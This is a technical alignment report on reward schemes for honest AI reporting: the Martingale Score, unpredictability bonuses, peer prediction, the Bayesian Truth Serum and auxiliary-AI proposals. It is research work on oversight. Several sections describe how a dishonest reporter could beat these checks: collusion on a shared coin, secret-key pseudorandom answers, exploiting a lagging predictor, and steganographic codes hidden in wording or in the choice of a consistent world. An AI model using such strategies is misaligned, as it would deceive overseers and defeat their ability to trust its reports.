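An outside observer will find this balance only if the reporter's probabilities match how often events actually happen. An honest reporter that gives a probability of 0.9 to events that happen half the time will tend to lower its reports as evidence arrives, and anyone who has noticed its overconfidence can predict the drop. The condition therefore applies to reporters that are both honest and well calibrated.

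Many uninformative or dishonest reports also pass this test. A reporter that always says 0.9 passes because its report never changes. A reporter that moves from 0.8 to either 0.7 or 0.9 on the flip of a coin passes too. A liar that believes *b* and reports 1 − *b* also passes, because if *b* does not change on average, neither does 1 − *b*.

### Measuring the condition in language models

He and colleagues treat a language model's written reasoning as a series of revisions to a belief, and fit a straight line to the revisions:

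Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + ε

Here b_prior is the probability before a revision, Δb is the change, and ε is the error left over. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero if the condition holds. A positive score means high probabilities tend to gain more, or lose less, than low ones. He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events, judged opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. They reasoned either step by step or in a debate between two copies of the same model. Some had no system prompt, some were prompted to question their own view, and some were prompted to argue only for what they already believed.

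With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain. It averaged 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView, 0.086 on paper review and 0.037 on forecasting. The abstract lists forecasting among the domains more prone to entrenchment, but it ranks lowest in both these averages and the paper's regression. The scores describe a single step of reasoning, and the effect can build up over many steps. On r/ChangeMyView, a score of 0.103 means a claim at 0.9 gains about 0.04 more per step than a claim at 0.5.

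The prompts made little difference to the overall averages, which were 0.082 with the prompt to defend existing beliefs, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.072 with the prompt to question them. All three negative scores in step-by-step reasoning came from paper review with the prompt to defend existing beliefs, which was intended to have the opposite effect. Debate did better in forecasting, where none of its 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

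Greater entrenchment was associated with less accurate forecasts. He et al. measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. For step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one above it. He et al. acknowledge that they did not demonstrate this link for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

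A positive score can have causes other than stubbornness. Suppose a model's first forecasts are too cautious, giving a probability of 0.6 to events that happen 90% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 10% of the time. If the model revises them to 0.9 and 0.1 after reasoning, its score is positive even though its forecasts have improved.

A score of zero doesn't establish good reasoning either. The proof that a rational reasoner scores zero assumes that b_prior varies between questions. If a reporter gives every question the same probability, the slope is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A reporter that gives different questions different probabilities but never revises them scores exactly 0, even though it is completely entrenched. Replacing every *b* with 1 − *b* leaves the score unchanged, so the score can't detect a reporter that consistently lies in this way.

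Gains on one measure of this kind may not carry over to others. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* trained models on one measure of truth-seeking and tested them on different ones. In about half of those tests, the training had no benefit or made the results worse.

The Martingale Score is also limited as a test of honesty because its probabilities come from a reader of the model's reasoning. He and colleagues have GPT-4o read the reasoning and, after each step, give the probability it would assign as an independent observer. Two human readers gave probabilities that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 (on 20 problems) and 0.72 (on 18), so GPT-4o's probabilities are a reasonable record of what the text would lead a reader to believe. If a model believed one thing and argued for another, its score would depend only on the argument.

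## What fails when the predictor shares the reporter's information or randomness?

So far, the outside predictor has seen only the picture, but a developer could show it more. The table below recomputes the bonus for three predictors. One sees only the picture, one also sees the private state Z (the world model's state), and one also has the reporter's random bits (the output of any random number generator the reporter uses). As in the previous table, the figures are in bits for the normal picture, leave out the factor λ, and assume that the outside predictor has learned the reporter's habits. They also assume it has unlimited computing power. The calculation is original to this report.

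| Reporter | Picture only | Picture and private state | Picture, private state and random bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior sampler seeded from the private state | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior sampler with its own coin | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outside predictor sees only the picture, so it can't distinguish a report based on knowledge from one generated from a random seed, and the honest reporter and both samplers tie as before.

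Adding the private state removes the honest reporter's bonus, because the state settles what it will say. Only the reporters that flip coins still earn anything. If graders still see only the picture, the argument behind the exponential formula now applies to each private state separately:

p(a|O,Z) = exp(r(a,O)/λ) / Σ exp(r(b,O)/λ)

Z does not appear on the right-hand side, so at the fixed point the report does not depend on the private state once the picture is known. With λ at 0.364, the reporter says "stolen" in 10% of scenes whether or not a thief has been there. Sharing the private state therefore breaks the tie between honesty and noise in favour of noise. This random sampler gets a total reward of 0.938, compared with 0.900 for the human simulator and 0.820 for the honest reporter.

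Knowledge of the world doesn't help a predictor guess a fair coin flip. The outside predictor can guess every report correctly only if the reporter is deterministic or the predictor has the reporter's random bits. Once the predictor has those bits, along with the picture and the state, no fixed way of answering earns a bonus. The version of the proposal that rejects every report the predictor guesses would then reject every report. Under the bonus version, the reporters' ranking would depend only on human grades, and the human simulator would come first.

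The game also loses its fixed point, as it did when the reporter could contradict a single named guess. Coin flips hidden from the predictor had prevented this. Limiting the bonus doesn't necessarily restore the fixed point. If the outside predictor gives every answer at least a 1% chance, an unexpected "stolen" still earns about 1.78, compared with 0.90 for an expected "safe".

In practice, an outside predictor is likely to have some of the relevant information. Suppose it can read the scale under the pedestal, but people can't, and the scale gives an abnormal reading in half of all thefts. The honest reporter's bonus falls from 0.469 to 0.283 bits, because the scale helps the predictor guess the reporter's answers. The seeded sampler's bonus stays at 0.469 bits, because its digits are independent of the scale.

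Giving the predictor too little information causes a different error. Suppose half of all scenes show the normal picture and half plainly show a robber leaving with the diamond. For an outside predictor that can't see the picture, the human simulator's answers have 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin flip, and the honest reporter's have 0.993 bits. The simulator now gets a bonus just because it can see the picture and the predictor can't.

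### Predictors with limited computing power

Some of the zeros in the table hold only if the outside predictor has unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, it may have all the information that determines a report and still be unable to compute the report.

The extreme case is a pseudorandom function from cryptography, which combines an input with a secret key. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from random ones. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of the software library JAX, which generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A reporter could encrypt the picture in the same way and use the result in place of the seeded sampler's digits to answer "safe" about nine times in ten.

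This reporter never consults the world model's state, so its answers carry no private information about the diamond. Suppose it uses a 256-bit key to answer questions about a million slightly different normal pictures. The key and the pictures determine every answer, so the series contains at most 256 bits of uncertainty, or about 0.0003 bits per report. For an outside predictor without the key, the surprisal would still average about 0.469 bits per report, or 469,000 bits in total.

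Finzi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They define a *time-bounded entropy*, which is roughly the average surprise that remains for the best short program that runs within a time limit. Take a generator that stretches a random key of k bits into n bits of output. Its ordinary entropy is k. For observers limited to polynomial time (a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), its time-bounded entropy is more than

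n − 2 − nε(k),

where ε(k) is the best advantage that any such observer has in distinguishing the output from random bits. For a secure generator, this advantage shrinks very quickly as the key gets longer. The result depends on an unproven but widely held conjecture that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

Past reports don't help the outside predictor either, except that it could memorise the answer to a picture that comes up twice. As Finzi and colleagues note, Yao showed in 1982 that passing every efficient test of randomness is equivalent to defeating every efficient attempt to guess the next bit. Guessing the next report from old ones is such an attempt.

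If the developer gives the outside predictor the key, the predictor can compute each answer itself and the bonus falls to zero. The key therefore belongs with the random bits in the table, even if it is a fixed part of the reporter's weights and the reporter never runs a random number generator.

A sampler that takes its seed from the private state can use the same trick. If it scrambles the digits first, an outside predictor may fail to reproduce the answer even if it can read the whole state. The Alignment Research Center similarly argues that when a reporter uses the world model's state as a seed, it may be very hard for a second model to recover the state from the answers, even if they contain the necessary information.

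A predictor's limited computing power can also help an honest reporter. In the drone example, suppose an outside predictor received the laser's data but, like the operator, couldn't interpret it. It would predict honest reports about the shapes poorly, so the bonus would reward the drone for its interpretation. With unlimited computing power, the predictor could interpret the data itself, and the bonus would disappear. But the reporter with the secret key earns its bonus from the same limitation.

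A reporter can be unpredictable just by doing something its particular outside predictor can't reproduce, even if ordinary training never produces a cipher. Finzi and colleagues suspect that smaller gaps in computing power also matter in machine learning, such as the gap between a network with a fixed number of steps and a model that reasons at length before answering. A reporter with enough spare computing power could also run the outside predictor and choose the answer the predictor rates less likely, without being shown its guess.

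### Copies and joint training

A natural choice for the outside predictor is a copy of the reporter that sees only the picture. The copy has the reporter's weights, including any secret key stored in them, and with training it may learn to use the key. It also starts with a good model of the reporter's habits.

However, a copy can also share the reporter's randomness. A language model usually chooses its words at random from probabilities it has computed, using a generator that starts from a seed. If a reporter ignores the private state and picks one of two answers with equal chance, a copy with the same prompt and seed will repeat its answer exactly. A copy with a different seed can at best give the probabilities. A developer who doesn't control the seeds may therefore measure a bonus of 0 bits on one run and 1 bit on another for the same reporter.

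The game also assumes that the two sides have separate objectives. Suppose instead that one network produces both the report and the guess, and that a developer trains all its weights on a single total. If *s* is the surprise, the reporter's part of the total is r + λs and the outside predictor's part is −μs, where μ is the weight the developer puts on good guesses. The total is

r + (λ − μ)s.

If λ equals μ, the surprise cancels out, and training favours whatever earns the best grades. If λ is smaller, training penalises unpredictable reports. If λ is larger, the network can raise its total without limit by making its predictions worse. No choice of weights restores the original game, so the developer has to update the reporter on its own reward and the outside predictor on its own surprise. Even then, any layers they share must not pass the private state to the outside predictor.

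The method also assumes that the outside predictor is up to date. In joint training, the two sides usually take turns, so the predictor can lag behind the reporter's current habits. Suppose a reporter alternates between telling the truth in one round and saying the opposite in the next, while the outside predictor always expects the previous round's habits. With λ at 0.364, the lying rounds earn 0.938 on average and the truthful rounds earn 1.578. The overall average is 1.258, well above the 0.938 that a consistently honest reporter gets with an up-to-date predictor, so the reporter is rewarded for changing its code. A developer can remove this surplus by freezing the reporter, training the outside predictor until it stops improving, and only then calculating the bonus, though every round of training then takes more computation.

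### Do different models make independent errors?

A developer could avoid the problems of copies by using another company's model as the outside predictor, but two models trained on much of the same text still share much of their knowledge and many of their mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, using a measure that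 corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy.

Later work found the same pattern in more specialised tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

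These studies compare models' answers with each other and do not train one model to predict another. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) come closer to the outside predictor's task in *Consensus is Not Verification*, where they asked five open models what percentage of language models would answer "yes" to a question. The estimates closely tracked the models' actual votes, but the models' confidence in their own answers was only weakly related to whether those answers were right. A language model may therefore predict another model's answers well without being good at judging what is true.

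If so, the bonus would be small for popular misconceptions, which is desirable, but also for honest answers that both models learned from the same text. The outside predictor already has most of the private state behind those answers, so what remains unpredictable is mostly noise, as in the table's second column.

Models may partly share even the noise in their answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, though no answer was right. Some pairs of models agreed more often than expected by chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. The pattern was similar whether the models always gave their most likely answer or sampled at random. A reporter that picks an answer by reacting to meaningless details in the picture may therefore be easier for another model to predict than a coin flip.

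Adding more outside predictors is another possible safeguard, since a reporter that exploits a blind spot in one might not fool the rest. Its value depends on how far their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

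k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the annotators. If outside predictors had equally correlated errors, nine of them would give about as much protection as two independent ones.

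Some evidence is more favourable to mixing models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on checking work against a list of requirements. The errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. A low overlap does not prove that errors are independent, though. If two checkers each failed on a random fifth of the items, then about 11% of the items that at least one got wrong would be errors for both. On all seven benchmarks in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement between model families predicted correct answers better than a single model's verdict did, though the whole panel still shared some errors.

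How the models differ seems to matter more than which company made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their written answers together. The combined file is smaller when two models' texts follow similar patterns. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is chance). The link between similarity and shared errors was modest, and even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance.

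A predictor copied from the reporter should be the least independent kind. The closest test of this is in *Verification Mirage* (2026), where six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after the analysis allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A copied predictor would probably anticipate the reporter's peculiar mistakes, so the test would give no credit for them. With a predictor from an unrelated model family, the test might count those mistakes as private knowledge until the predictor had seen enough reports to learn the pattern.

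### What the designer has to settle

The outside predictor needs to see everything the graders see, or the human simulator will earn a bonus for reporting what is already on their screen. It must not see the facts that the honest reporter is supposed to reveal. If a sensor reading or document reaches the agent after training, a developer can withhold it from the predictor. It is much harder to withhold knowledge that the agent and the predictor both absorbed from their training text.

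Whether to give the outside predictor the reporter's randomness is a separate decision. The most useful arrangement, which the table leaves out, gives the predictor the picture and the reporter's random bits, including any secret key, but not the private state. The fair coin and the sampler with its own coin then score zero, while the honest reporter still scores 0.469 bits. A fixed point can still exist, because the private state varies and the outside predictor has no access to it.

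To make this work, the developer has to generate and record the reporter's random numbers and block every other source of chance, such as hardware timing. The outside predictor also needs enough computing power to use what it receives. Even then, the sampler seeded from the private state earns the same 0.469 bits as the honest reporter, because its seed is in the state that the developer has to hide.

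## Can a reward tell private information from noise?

A sampler that draws its answers from an irrelevant detail of the world model's state, such as drifting dust, earns the same bonus as an honest reporter, because the outside predictor can't guess either one's answers. A second observer that also knows whether the diamond is there could separate the two, because its report helps to predict the honest reporter's answer but not the sampler's. The repaired reward therefore goes to a report that is hard to predict from the picture alone but easy to predict from the picture and the second observer's report together.

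### Scoring what two reports share

Call the other observer the peer, and let *b* be its report. To keep the formulas short, consider only scenes with the same picture. The outside predictor's surprise at the answer *a* is −log P(a). An informed predictor that has also heard the peer has a surprise of −log P(a|b). The score is the difference between them:

−log P(a) + log P(a|b) = log [P(a|b)/P(a)]

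The reward is positive when the peer's report B makes the answer A more likely and negative when it makes A less likely. Its average over all pairs of reports is H(A) − H(A|B), the mutual information I(A;B).

Suppose the peer in the vault reads the scale under the pedestal, which gives an abnormal reading in half of all thefts and never otherwise. When the honest reporter says "stolen", the score is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits if the peer reports an abnormal reading, and −0.93 bits if the reading is normal, because a normal reading makes theft less likely. "Safe" with a normal reading scores 0.07 bits. The honest reporter's average score is 0.186 bits.

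The table compares this score with the original bonus, in bits. The peer can't see the sampler's seed. These figures were calculated for this report.

| Reporter | Unpredictability bonus | Score, peer always knows what happened | Score, peer reads the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.186 |
| Consistent liar | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.186 |
| Posterior sampler | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
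| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin and the sampler now get no reward. The liar still scores the same as the honest reporter, so human grades are still needed to tell them apart. A weak peer also means the score must be given more weight. The honest reporter's average grade is 0.08 below the human simulator's. To make up that gap, each bit of score must be worth at least 0.43 grade points when the peer has only the scale, compared with 0.17 when the peer is fully informed.

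A result called the data-processing inequality explains why adding noise doesn't help. Let A be an answer and A′ the answer after the reporter has altered it at random, using randomness unrelated to anything the peer knows. The information that A and A′ together carry about B can be split in two ways:

I(A;B) + I(A′;B|A) = I(A′;B) + I(A;B|A′)

The second term on the left is zero, because the altered answer adds no information about B for someone who already has the original. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(A′;B) ≤ I(A;B). The same inequality holds for a family of measures besides the logarithmic one, as Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) explain in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*.

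The inequality compares a report only with a noisier version of the same report. It doesn't rule out a higher score for a report about something else that the reporter and the peer both know.

### Peer prediction

Economists developed this kind of score for people. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes peer prediction, a method for getting honest reviews of products, papers and grant proposals when nobody can check the reviews against the facts. The method uses each person's review to forecast another person's, and pays the first reviewer according to the accuracy of the forecast. Paying reviewers to agree with each other would not work, because a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, and would hide the bad experience to match.

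In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of its raters and a bad one pleases 45%, so 65% of raters are pleased overall. If one rater is pleased, the next will be pleased with probability 0.71. If the first is displeased, that probability is 0.54. The center, which collects the reports, turns each rater's report into one of these forecasts about the next rater, the peer. It then pays the rater the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual report.

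A displeased rater who expects the peer to report honestly gets −0.69 on average for reporting displeasure and −0.75 for claiming to be pleased. (The logarithms are natural, and the center can add a constant to make the payments positive.) Honesty earns more even though the peer will probably be pleased. A logarithmic payment is highest on average when the forecast equals the true probability, by the same inequality that gave the outside predictor its best guess. The center uses that forecast only if the rater reports honestly.

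This payment is ln P(b|a). By Bayes' rule, P(b|a)/P(b) = P(a|b)/P(a), so the payment differs from the score above only by ln P(b), which the rater can't influence.

Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium, which means that each rater does strictly worse by deviating while the others are honest. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The raters and the center share a common prior: before anyone tries the product, they agree on how likely each quality is and how often each quality pleases people.
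- Once the product's quality is fixed, one rater's impression says nothing more about another's.
- Different impressions lead to different forecasts of the peer's report.
- Raters care only about their average payment.

The common prior is a demanding assumption. If a rater knows something relevant that the center doesn't, the center's forecast from an honest report will differ from the rater's own, and the rater may earn a higher reward by distorting the report. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters report their prior beliefs too, preferably before they try the product. Two AI systems trained on different data could easily have different priors, and a developer who doesn't know what the systems know would have trouble specifying either one.

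Raters may also have an outside stake, such as a bribe from the seller. The center can outweigh it by multiplying every payment by a large enough constant. In the example, a displeased rater gains so little from honesty that the constant would have to be more than 12 to outweigh a bribe worth 1 point. For a reporter that gets human grades as well as a score, the grades play the same role as the bribe.

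The theorem also doesn't rule out other equilibria. If every rater always claims to be pleased, each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, while honest raters average −0.63. (Both figures were calculated for this report from the published example.) Always claiming to be pleased is an equilibrium because no rater can score higher by deviating alone. Swapping the two answers isn't an equilibrium in this example, because the swapped reports no longer fit the center's forecasts. If the two answers were exactly symmetrical, the center couldn't detect a swap, and the swapped equilibrium would score the same as the honest one.

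Waggoner and Chen (2014) argue in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that empty equilibria of this kind are almost impossible to avoid in any scheme without verification. They study games that reward two players for giving similar answers, such as an online image-labelling game. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", in case the other player doesn't know the species. They prove that such games have a strict equilibrium in which players report only their common knowledge: what both know, both know that both know, and so on. They also prove that no scheme can reliably obtain anything more specific without restricting how the players' information is related.

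### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, from 2004, keeps the common prior but doesn't require the organiser to know it. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The answer *k* then earns an information score of

ln (x̄ₖ/ȳₖ),

where x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who actually gave the answer and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.) An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even when few people give it.

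Suppose a large group honestly rates a bad product from the example above, and 55% report being displeased. The pleased raters predict that 29% will be displeased, and the displeased raters predict 46%. The geometric mean of all the predictions is 37.5%, so "displeased" scores ln(0.55/0.375) = 0.38, and "pleased" scores −0.30.

People who hold an opinion tend to expect more company than people who don't, since their own opinion is evidence about everyone else's. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Write ω for the actual state of the world, here the product's quality. In a very large group of honest respondents, the information score of *k* equals the average over peers *j* of

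ln [P(ω|j,k)/P(ω|j)].

This is how much learning the answer *k* would raise the probability that a peer with answer *j* assigns to the truth. Combining the respondent's own answer with the peer's gives the probability that the respondent's evidence supports. As in peer prediction, a logarithmic payment makes this the best probability for the respondent to aim for.

A second payment rewards accurate predictions: α × Σ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ/x̄ₖ), where yₖ is the share the respondent predicted and α is a positive constant. It is highest, at zero, when the prediction is exactly right.

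Prelec proved that honest answers and honest predictions together form a strict equilibrium. The theorem assumes infinitely many respondents who share a prior and whose opinions are independent given the state of the world. It also assumes that people with different opinions have different beliefs about the state of the world. Other researchers later adapted the method to small groups.

No equilibrium gives a higher average information score than honesty, but some tie with it. For example, every score stays the same if everyone swaps "pleased" and "displeased" in both answers and predictions. If everyone says "pleased" and predicts that everyone will, each information score is ln(1/1) = 0, lower than the average of 0.08 for honest raters in the example. But when α is 1, honesty has no such advantage in average total payment, because the two payments then add up to zero across the group whatever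 people say.

### Two reporters with the same coin

The data-processing inequality covers only noise that the peer doesn't share. If two honest reporters are each right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no fact with even odds, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An agreement scores log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.444 bits and a disagreement scores log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.644 bits, so the average score is about 0.096 bits.

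Now suppose both reporters ignore the fact and copy one shared coin flip, which the outside predictor can't see. They always agree, and each agreement scores log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. That is more than ten times the honest average, for answers that are right only half the time. The developer could keep using the probabilities for honest reports, as in peer prediction, rather than updating them to match the reporters' new behavior. The coin-copiers would then score 0.444 bits on every question, still more than four times the honest average.

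The shared coin could be a seed in a world model. Two reporters that read the same world model can both draw their answers from the same digits about dust. A peer with its own world model and sensors wouldn't have those digits, so the seeded sampler would score zero, but the peer would still have to know about the diamond. Even separate models can share quirks, and this shared noise need not be weaker than shared knowledge. The answers of the two honest reporters above have a correlation of only 0.36, close to the highest that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found between models responding to meaningless strings, though the comparison is loose because those models had four options instead of two.

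Human reviewers can coordinate without any coin, by judging whatever is easiest to judge. Kong and Schoenebeck give an example in which graders may judge an essay by its quality, its writing style or its length. Each of these is good or bad (or long or short) with even odds. A grader's impression is right 70% of the time for quality, 90% for style and always for length. An original calculation from these figures gives the information that two graders' reports share:

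| What both graders report | How often each is right | Shared information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 70% | 0.019 |
| Writing style | 90% | 0.320 |
| Length | 100% | 1 |

A reward for shared information would therefore give graders over fifty times as much reward for measuring the essay's length as for judging the essay. Unlike the copied coin, length is a real property of the essay, and reports of it are accurate, but they don't answer the question the graders were asked.

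Kong and Schoenebeck's remedy relies on careful graders usually knowing what a careless grader would say, but not vice versa. Their scheme asks people for their own answers and for predictions of what less informed people would answer, and it pays more for information higher in this hierarchy of information. Some versions require the designer to know the hierarchy in advance, and another learns it from many tasks.

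The vault has the same kind of hierarchy, since a reporter that can read the world model's state can also work out what a person would conclude from the picture. The developer can apply the remedy there through the outside predictor. If the predictor is given everything the two reporters share except the knowledge the developer wants, then P(a|b) equals P(a) for any answer based on the shared extras, and the score is log 1 = 0. In the essay example, giving the predictor the essay's length would make reports of length score zero. But the developer has to identify each of these extras, and a seed buried in a world model is much harder to find than the length of an essay.

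### Answers that help another AI

The Alignment Research Center received many contest entries that replaced the peer with an auxiliary AI, a second model trained to do a task using the reporter's answers. The reporter earned a reward if its answers improved the auxiliary AI's performance. In the most common version, the task was to guess the world model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. Other entries had the auxiliary AI predict future observations, tamper with sensors, or protect them from tampering. Some gave it only a few answers, while others let it question the reporter until it had a complete picture of the scene.

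The formula is the same as before, with the state *z* in place of the peer's report. The answer's value is log [P(z|a)/P(z)], which measures how much the answer raises the probability that the auxiliary AI gives to the actual activations. With unlimited computing power, the auxiliary AI would gain as much from the seeded sampler as from the honest reporter, because both answers carry 0.469 bits about the state.

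For this reason, the Center considers the proposal most plausible when the auxiliary AI has limited computing power. "The diamond is gone" is a simple fact, and it is relevant to many other parts of the scene, such as what a thief is carrying. A limited AI could easily use that fact but might be unable to recover scrambled digits from an answer.

The Center replies that a reporter could hide a code in its answers (steganography), for example by varying the wording without changing the meaning. If a reporter can choose among 16 equally good phrasings, the choice can carry 4 bits, more than eight times as much as an honest answer to the vault question. The auxiliary AI learns the code in training, while a person reading the answers sees nothing unusual.

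A reporter could also answer questions that people can't settle with whatever its code requires. A code that used "safe" and "stolen" equally often could carry one bit per answer, about twice as much as honest answers do. The Center regards such channels as almost always available, so entries that failed against them received only honorable mentions.

Entrants proposed two main repairs. One removes the reporter's freedom to choose its wording, either by reducing each answer to its meaning or by asking only questions with few possible answers. The other checks answers for consistency, so that the reporter can't make up each one separately. If the reporter says a thief took the diamond, its answers about the door, the alarm and the thief's route have to fit that story. Together, these repairs could make a hidden code much harder to compute.

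To defeat both repairs, the reporter would have to encode its message in the choice of a whole possible world. Of the many worlds that fit the picture, it would pick one whose details encode the message and answer every question consistently with that world. The Center's simplest example is a detail unconnected with anything else, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A developer could avoid asking about the moon, but a scene that may involve tampering has many relevant details that the picture leaves open. One of them is whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code.

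The Center acknowledges that encoding information this way may not be computationally feasible in general. It needed only some conceivable cases where the encoding is feasible, and it considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world. Entries that failed only under that assumption won prizes and were the largest group of winners.

### Cut-offs and small samples

The theorems for peer prediction and the Bayesian Truth Serum are about average scores, but the version of the proposal that accepts or rejects each report uses a cut-off. A strategy with a lower average score may pass the cut-off more often.

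In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) define a stronger kind of truthfulness for this situation. If the peer is honest, an honest agent must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to score *t* or more, for every cut-off *t*. Honesty is then the best choice for any agent that prefers higher scores, however unevenly it values them. Zhang and colleagues found that no existing mechanism meets this standard without strong assumptions about how the agents' observations are related.

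One of their cases is the Peer Truth Serum, which pays for matching the peer's answer and pays more for matching on rare answers. If an answer's usual frequency is R, a match earns 1/R. With the product figures above, a match on "displeased" earns 1/0.35 = 2.86 and a match on "pleased" earns 1.54. Honest raters average 1.18 per question, while a rater who always says "displeased" averages only 1. But if the developer accepts only answers that score at least 2, the honest rater passes 16% of the time and the other rater passes 35% of the time. (These figures are an original calculation.)

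A simple fix is for the developer to rescale the score to lie between 0 and 1 and award a single prize with that probability. Since the agent can only win or lose, a higher average score always means a better chance of winning. But this lottery adds a lot of randomness, so the developer needs more questions to distinguish careful work from careless work.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a mechanism called enforced agreement for questions with two answers. It fixes in advance how often each answer should appear, flips surplus answers at random until the frequencies match, and then rewards agreement. An agent therefore can't gain by giving the popular answer more often. They prove that the mechanism meets the stronger standard when the agents' observations are positively correlated, but it doesn't extend to questions with three or more answers. Two reporters can still defeat it by copying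 the same evenly balanced coin, because they will always agree and the guarantee assumes that the peer is honest.

A developer who doesn't know the probabilities in the score has to estimate them from the reports, which introduces an error. Suppose two reporters answer by flipping separate fair coins, and the developer has their answers to only two questions. A quarter of the time, both reporters give one "yes" and one "no", which makes their answers look perfectly related. The estimated mutual information is 1 bit in those cases and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25 bits even though the reports share no information.

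Asking more questions shrinks this error, but no fixed number of questions removes it. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, looked for measures of shared information that a developer can estimate without bias. A suitable measure must be zero for unrelated reports and must never rise when an agent garbles its observations. Rewarding agents by such a measure makes honesty optimal whatever the peer's strategy, as long as the questions are independent and alike and each agent uses the same strategy on every question.

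They prove that three or fewer questions are never enough. With four or five questions and two possible answers, only one measure works, apart from changes of scale. It is called determinant mutual information:

16 × (F₁₁F₂₂ − F₁₂F₂₁)²

Here F₁₁ is the probability that both agents say "yes", F₂₂ is the probability that both say "no", and the other two are the probabilities of each kind of disagreement. The proof uses the fact that, with *k* questions, a developer can estimate without bias only polynomials of degree *k* or less in these probabilities. For two possible answers, any suitable polynomial must contain the squared bracket, which has degree four, as a factor. With six questions, other measures become possible.

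To calculate the payment for four questions, the developer splits them into two pairs. A pair scores +1 if the agents agreed on "yes" once and on "no" once, −1 if they disagreed once in each direction, and 0 otherwise. The payment is 4 times the product of the two scores. For the two honest reporters who are each right 80% of the time, the payment averages 0.13 but is zero in about 92% of rounds. Aznag and colleagues show that averaging over every order of the questions gives the least variable payment possible for a fixed number of questions.

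When there are more than two answers, the determinant can be zero even though the agents' reports share information. This happens, for example, if the agents can tell apart only two of three possible states. Aznag and colleagues offer an alternative, based on a quadratic scoring rule, that avoids this problem. It needs no more than three questions on average, although the number varies from round to round.

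None of this changes which reporters tie or win. If one reporter reports the opposite of what it believes, the bracketed term changes sign but its square stays the same, so the average reward is still 0.13. If both reporters report the result of the same fair coin flip, the average reward is 1, the highest possible.

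## Do these rewards make language models more truthful?

The theorems behind peer prediction and the Bayesian Truth Serum apply to people who choose their answers to maximise a payment. A language model that has never received the payment has no incentive to answer differently because of it. Some researchers create that incentive by training models on the scores from these methods. Others leave the models unchanged and use the scores to choose among their answers.

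### Training a model to help predict another's answers

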